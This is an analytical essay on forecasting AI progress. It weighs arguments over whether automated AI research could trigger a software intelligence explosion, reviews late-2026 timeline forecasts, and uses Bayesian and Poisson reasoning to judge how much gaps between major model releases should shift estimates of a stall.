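Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the loop is probably strong enough. It finds that AI software has likely improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, fully automated research would therefore accelerate even with fixed computing power, and could produce far better systems within months.

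AI's recent success in mathematics led Patel (2026) to a similar view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because of its progress in fields where computers can check results. Computers can check some AI research too. Patel and Han note that an automated researcher could test a change to the training data by training a model on it. Feedback on the choice of a research direction comes more slowly.

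### Why the loop may be too weak

Naam reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026, estimating that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times its current strength to sustain itself. Naam argues that each further advance is harder to find, that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra accepts much of this, since the tenfold figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but disagrees with Naam about how strong the loop is.

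Naam's estimate came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic and relied partly on OpenAI's data. If Anthropic's researchers really are ten times as fast, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thought. Naam accepts that the estimate could be too low, pointing out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

Much of the dispute depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an economic model in which the two are only partly interchangeable. If computing power K stays fixed and labour is L, research output is

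(0.5·K^ρ + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.4, a value that fits labour and machinery in American manufacturing, making labour ten times as fast raises output 2.5-fold. Making it infinitely fast raises output only about sixfold, because every idea still has to be tested by experiment. A sixfold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into two months, so this limit would rule out a runaway process but not a very large acceleration.

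Evidence from AI companies has not settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied four developers from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of its model gave opposite answers. The data end before AI agents could do much research, so the relationship it estimated may have changed.

The time each trip around the loop takes also limits a speed-up. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. OpenAI's last two major base models came out about five or six months apart. At that rate, only four or five generations fit into two years, however much each one improves on the last. Improvements that don't require a new base model can arrive sooner.

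Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI does speed up its own development, but that this will not lead to a fast take-off. Lambert still expected a year or more of rapid progress.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is similarly sceptical. In an interview with Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone would set off an explosion in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he does not expect progress to stall next year. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

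### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

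They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' self-reported gains in speed exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its own work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
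| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own reports. The group takes METR's central figures to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. If the overall pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, instead of 2, the same 80% share for AI would give a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold.

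The group's model had also given less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November. The surprise could mean that progress is accelerating faster than the model allows, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues discuss possible faults in the model but reach no firm conclusion. A forecaster who found the model convincing in August should give both explanations some weight, and so change their forecast less than the model's forecast changes when METR's estimate is assumed to be correct.

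Several of the methods reach 2027 or 2028 by extending recent trends, without assuming any compounding. They therefore depend mainly on whether the abilities they track are enough to replace researchers. The short horizons in OpenAI's real work are a reason to doubt that they are. A steady trend could bring enormous changes by 2028, but a superhuman AI researcher could arrive later even if progress never slowed.

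### What should change the estimate

Based on the historical record of other technologies, there is a 26% chance of less than half the expected growth over two years, a 48% chance of growth near the trend, and a 26% chance of much more. For AI in 2027 and 2028, the chance of a stall should be lower, because the inputs have room to grow for at least another year and progress shows no clear sign of slowing. The chance of a speed-up should be higher because of Anthropic's faster pace, but not much higher, because neither ECI nor METR's own index showed an industry-wide break from the trend in 2026.

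A reasonable estimate is therefore 15% for a stall, 50% for a steady trend and 35% for a speed-up. A stall means that the frontier gains less than seven ECI points a year, half its recent rate, and a speed-up means that it gains more than 21. These probabilities are judgements, and figures ten percentage points higher or lower would also be defensible.

New evidence should shift the estimate according to how likely that evidence would be under each outcome. Suppose the frontier gains fewer than four ECI points in nine months. The chance of this might be 50% in a stall, 5% with a steady trend and 2% in a speed-up. Multiplying these by the starting chances of 15%, 50% and 35% gives 7.5, 2.5 and 0.7, so the chance of a stall rises from 15% to 7.5/10.7, or 70%.

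The table applies the same method to other observations that could come by the end of 2027, with results rounded to the nearest 5%. Several of these observations would tend to occur together, so their effects can't simply be added. The results apply only if the tests still have room for higher scores.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it in a stall, a steady trend, a speed-up | Stall | Steady | Speed-up |
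|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Commentators announce a wall after a disappointing release | 95%, 90%, 85% | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| The frontier gains fewer than four ECI points in nine months | 50%, 5%, 2% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Leading companies cut their planned spending on computing by a third | 40%, 10%, 5% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Governments or companies impose binding limits on training | 30%, 8%, 4% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
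| Anthropic's pace returns to its level before October 2025 | 70%, 45%, 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls at its old, slow rate for six months | 70%, 50%, 20% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| The horizon on a fixed sample of real work doubles in under 100 days | 10%, 30%, 60% | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI's ECI trend becomes at least 1.5 times as steep for six months | 5%, 15%, 60% | 5% | 25% | 70% |

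## How often to expect major model releases

We can estimate how many major releases to expect each year by dividing the frontier's yearly growth by the gain from a typical major release. If the frontier keeps gaining 14 ECI points a year, as it has since September 2024, and a typical major release adds 3.5 points, we should expect about four a year. A stall (under seven points a year) would mean fewer than two, and a speed-up (over 21 points a year) would mean more than six. To compare these numbers with actual releases, we first need to decide which releases count as major.

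### Why version numbers and publicity will not do

The rule for what qualifies as a major release has to be set before counting, because people who judge each launch as it comes can include or dismiss it to suit what they already believe. Version numbers don't provide such a rule, because companies choose them freely. OpenAI's move from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in September 2026 suggests a new generation, and GPT-6 Astra was a large step for the company, scoring six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from many tests. But its score of 53 only matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out two days earlier, so it did not raise the frontier on that index.

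The version number then rose only slightly, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

The publicity a release gets is also a poor guide to how big an advance it is. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview was probably a bigger advance over its predecessors than Astra was, but it went to only about 40 partner organisations.

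Two rules give a more useful count:

- **Loose rule:** count every general-purpose text model that its developer presents as its best so far and opens to the public. Public previews count, but small models, specialised models and limited tests do not.
- **Strict rule:** count a public model only if its ECI is at least 2.5 points above that of the last model that counted.

At 14 points a year, a gain of 2.5 points takes about 65 days. That is half of METR's 131-day doubling time, so a model that only just passes the strict rule should have a time horizon about 41% longer than the last one.

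### The record under the loose rule

The table lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google releases that pass the loose rule. Most dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's developer updates (2026). The table uses the date from endoflife.date, a site that tracks product versions, where that date is one day earlier.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
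|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Spring 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | – |
| Summer 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
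| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | – |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 Sep) | – |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 4 (13 Oct) |

These 26 releases came about 26 days apart on average, or 14 a year, with a standard deviation of 20 days. The shortest gap was two days and the longest was 75, from May to August 2025. Thirteen of the releases came in 2025 and thirteen in the first 11 months of 2026, so the pace of flagship releases hardly changed.

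OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship model every nine or ten weeks on average. Google released one every 22 weeks on average, and twice went almost eight months without one. A long gap between one company's releases is therefore weak evidence about the pace of the whole industry.

The count leaves out some well-known models because they were not their company's best. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price, and Google's Flash models are its smaller, cheaper line.

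### The record under the strict rule

Five models met the strict rule between the release of o1 in December 2024, with an ECI of 142.7, and mid-June 2026. The scores come from Epoch AI and from reports of its rankings.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over last major release | Days since last major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 120 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 | 2.9 | 113 |
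| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | 4.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 157 | 3 | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 160 | 3 | 63 |

The mean gap between major releases is 98 days, with a standard deviation of 22 days, which gives the estimate of four major releases a year. The mean gain is about 3.5 points.

Each gap is shorter than the one before, but the last gap depends on a one-point change in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. *Four Models, Three Points Apart*, from Tech Jacks Solutions, reported that Epoch AI first gave the model 159, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161. By June the score was 160, according to ProPakistani, and Claude Fable 5 had 161. If GPT-5.5 Pro had stayed at 159, it would have missed the margin for a major release by half a point. Fable 5 would then have been the fifth major release, 110 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the apparent acceleration would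 have disappeared.

Widening the margin to 3.5 points would leave only o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro on the list. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158 in the April rankings reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. Someone who prefers this margin would expect two or three major releases a year and wait longer before worrying about a gap between them.

### Image models

For image generators, the loose rule gives ten releases from OpenAI and Google. The table leaves out experimental versions and the cheapest models.

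| OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (23 Apr 2025) | Imagen 4 (24 Jun 2025) |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (16 Dec 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (26 Aug 2025) |
| GPT-Image-2 (21 Apr 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro Image (20 Nov 2025) |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (8 Sep 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (26 Feb 2026) |
| GPT-Image-2.6 (4 Nov 2026) | Successor to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (6 Oct 2026) |

The mean gap is 62 days and the standard deviation is 36. ECI does not cover image generation, so a strict rule would need another measure, such as a lead of 100 points in blind preference ratings.

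### More launches need not mean faster progress

A developer whose technology improves steadily can release many small updates or a few large ones. If capability doubles every T days and releases come g days apart, each release multiplies capability by

2^(g/T)

With T at 131 days, the yearly total is the same however often the developer releases.

| Days between releases | Releases a year | Each release multiplies the time horizon by | Growth in a year |
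|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 1.17 | 6.9-fold |
| 65 | 5.6 | 1.41 | 6.9-fold |
| 98 | 3.7 | 1.68 | 6.9-fold |
| 180 | 2.0 | 2.59 | 6.9-fold |

Launches coming twice as often are evidence that progress has sped up only if each launch still brings as large a gain as before. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within 43 days in the summer of 2026. If they followed the 131-day doubling trend, each of the two updates improved on its predecessor by only about 12%. Many users would notice the three launches without noticing improvements of that size.

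Slow releases can make progress look slower than it is. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' release pace. The new model gained six points at once on Artificial Analysis's index.

The strict rule largely avoids this problem. If a company splits one large advance into four small releases, only the one that takes the total gain past 2.5 points counts. The number of major releases in a year can't exceed the frontier's total gain divided by this margin. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, the limit is 5.6. A lasting rise above that would be evidence of faster progress, unlike a rise in the loose count.

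### How surprising a silence is

The simplest model of irregular events is the Poisson model, which assumes that a release is equally likely on every day, whatever happened before. Suppose there are λ releases a year on average, and divide a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of a release in each slice is about λt/n, so the chance that all n slices pass without one is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

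P(no release in time t) = e^(−λt)

If major releases come at random times, averaging four a year, the chance of going three months without one is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance is 14% for six months and 2% for a year. A quarter without a major release is therefore common even when the pace hasn't slowed.

We can now update the chance of a stall as before. Suppose a stall would mean one major release a year. This is a deeper stall than the one given a 15% chance earlier, so let it start at 10%. Six silent months would then have a probability of e^(−0.5), or 61%, in a stall and 14% otherwise. The updated chance of a stall is

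(0.10 × 0.61) / (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90 × 0.14) ≈ 33%

| Months without a major release | Probability at four a year | Probability at one a year | Chance of a stall, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 78% | 19% |
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 33% |
| 9 | 5% | 47% | 51% |
| 12 | 2% | 37% | 69% |

The result depends on the assumed rate. If three major releases a year were normal, six months without one would raise the chance of a stall to only 23%.

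### Where the model fails

Major releases, as the strict rule defines them, become more likely the longer it has been since the last one, because progress builds up between launches and makes it easier for the next model to pass the margin. Under the Poisson model, a release is just as likely the day after a launch as after ten weeks without one. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, but under the strict rule the gaps had a standard deviation of 22 days and a mean of 98. Five gaps are too few to measure the spread well, but they suggest that the Poisson model overestimates the chance of a long gap.

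We can allow for this by supposing that each major release needs four smaller advances, which arrive at random. At the normal rate of 16 advances a year, the chance of six months passing without a major release is only 4%. In a stall, with four advances a year, that chance is 86%. A six-month gap would then raise the probability of a stall from 10% to 69%, instead of to 33%.

Clusters of releases, by contrast, make long gaps more likely. Gemini 3 set off a flurry of announcements in late 2025, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" and moved staff to GPT-5.2 to speed it up, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. If rivals' major releases always came in pairs, four releases a year would amount to only two independent events.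 The chance of six months without a major release would then rise from 14% to 37%.

Releases are less clustered than stories about companies responding to rivals suggest. If the 26 releases had been scattered at random over the same period, about six of the gaps between them would have lasted a week or less, which is about what happened. Companies do respond to each other, but chance alone would produce many of the launches that look like responses.

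Companies also hold models back from the public. Mythos Preview went to selected partners on 7 April 2026, 63 days before the public could use a model of its class. Google was using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally in May, according to Evertune, which tracks AI products, but it didn't open a new flagship, Gemini 4, to the public until October. Only vetted cybersecurity defenders had Gemini 4 for the first 13 days. Companies may therefore be making rapid progress even when they release nothing to the public.

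Safety reviews and legal requirements can delay releases at several companies at once. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing after finding that the model might cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the staged launch that followed with Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch to comply with a US export-control directive, and restored it 19 days later.

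The calculation should include these delays as a third possibility. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a stall and another 10% chance that safety reviews or regulation reduce public releases to one a year while the technology keeps improving. After six months without a release, the chance of a stall is 26%, the chance of delays is also 26%, and the chance that nothing has changed is 47%. Someone who ignored the possibility of delays would put the chance of a stall at 33%. News of a legal order or a postponed launch should lower the chance of a stall below 26%.

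### Rules for reading the news

Under the Poisson model, the wait for the next major release has about a 5% chance of lasting at least three times the average gap, so it is reasonable to be surprised by a wait that long.

| Type of release | Mean gap | Surprising silence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagships from any of the three companies | 26 days | 11 weeks |
| Flagships from OpenAI alone | 70 days | 7 months |
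| Flagships from Google alone | 154 days | 15 months |
| Major releases under the strict rule | About 3 months | 9 months, or 6 if releases are as regular as they have been |
| Image models from OpenAI or Google | 62 days | 6 months |

An unexpectedly long wait for a major release is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't by itself show that progress has stalled. GPT-4 led ECI for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the frontier began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so anyone who had taken GPT-4's long lead for a lasting plateau would have been wrong.

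One unusually large jump should change the expected level of capability much more than the expected pace of progress. Suppose six major releases came 98 days apart on a trend of 14 points a year, except that the last landed five points above the trend line. Extrapolating from the last two releases gives 33 points a year, while a straight line fitted to all six gives about 17 points a year. If the extra five points are real and the old pace resumes, each later level will arrive about four months earlier than the original trend predicted.

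Mythos Preview was a test of this rule. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from Anthropic's chart that it scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic calculated that the trend became 4.3 times as steep if the break came at Opus 4.6, but only 1.9 times as steep if it came one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The essay estimated a time horizon of 87 hours from the jump, but METR later measured about 17 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. The essay concluded that the jump was probably an outlier, though progress might stay somewhat faster than before. A forecaster should wait for a second release above the old trend before changing the expected pace much.

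Evaluations take time, so nobody can apply the strict rule on launch day. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to prepare, run and check its evaluation of a new model, which involves about 1,000 runs, and it often has to repeat some for technical reasons. It also skips some models. For the six flagships from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.4, its results appeared between 15 and 77 days after launch, with a median of about six weeks. Epoch AI can be faster, and it had a score for Fable 5 within a week.

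Recent weeks should therefore not count as time without a major release until the models launched in them have been scored. If no model released since 1 January has passed the strict rule by 1 July, but those launched after mid-May have no scores yet, the known gap is four and a half months. On the simple Poisson model, a gap of that length raises a 10% chance of a stall to about 25%, rather than the 33% that a full six months would give.
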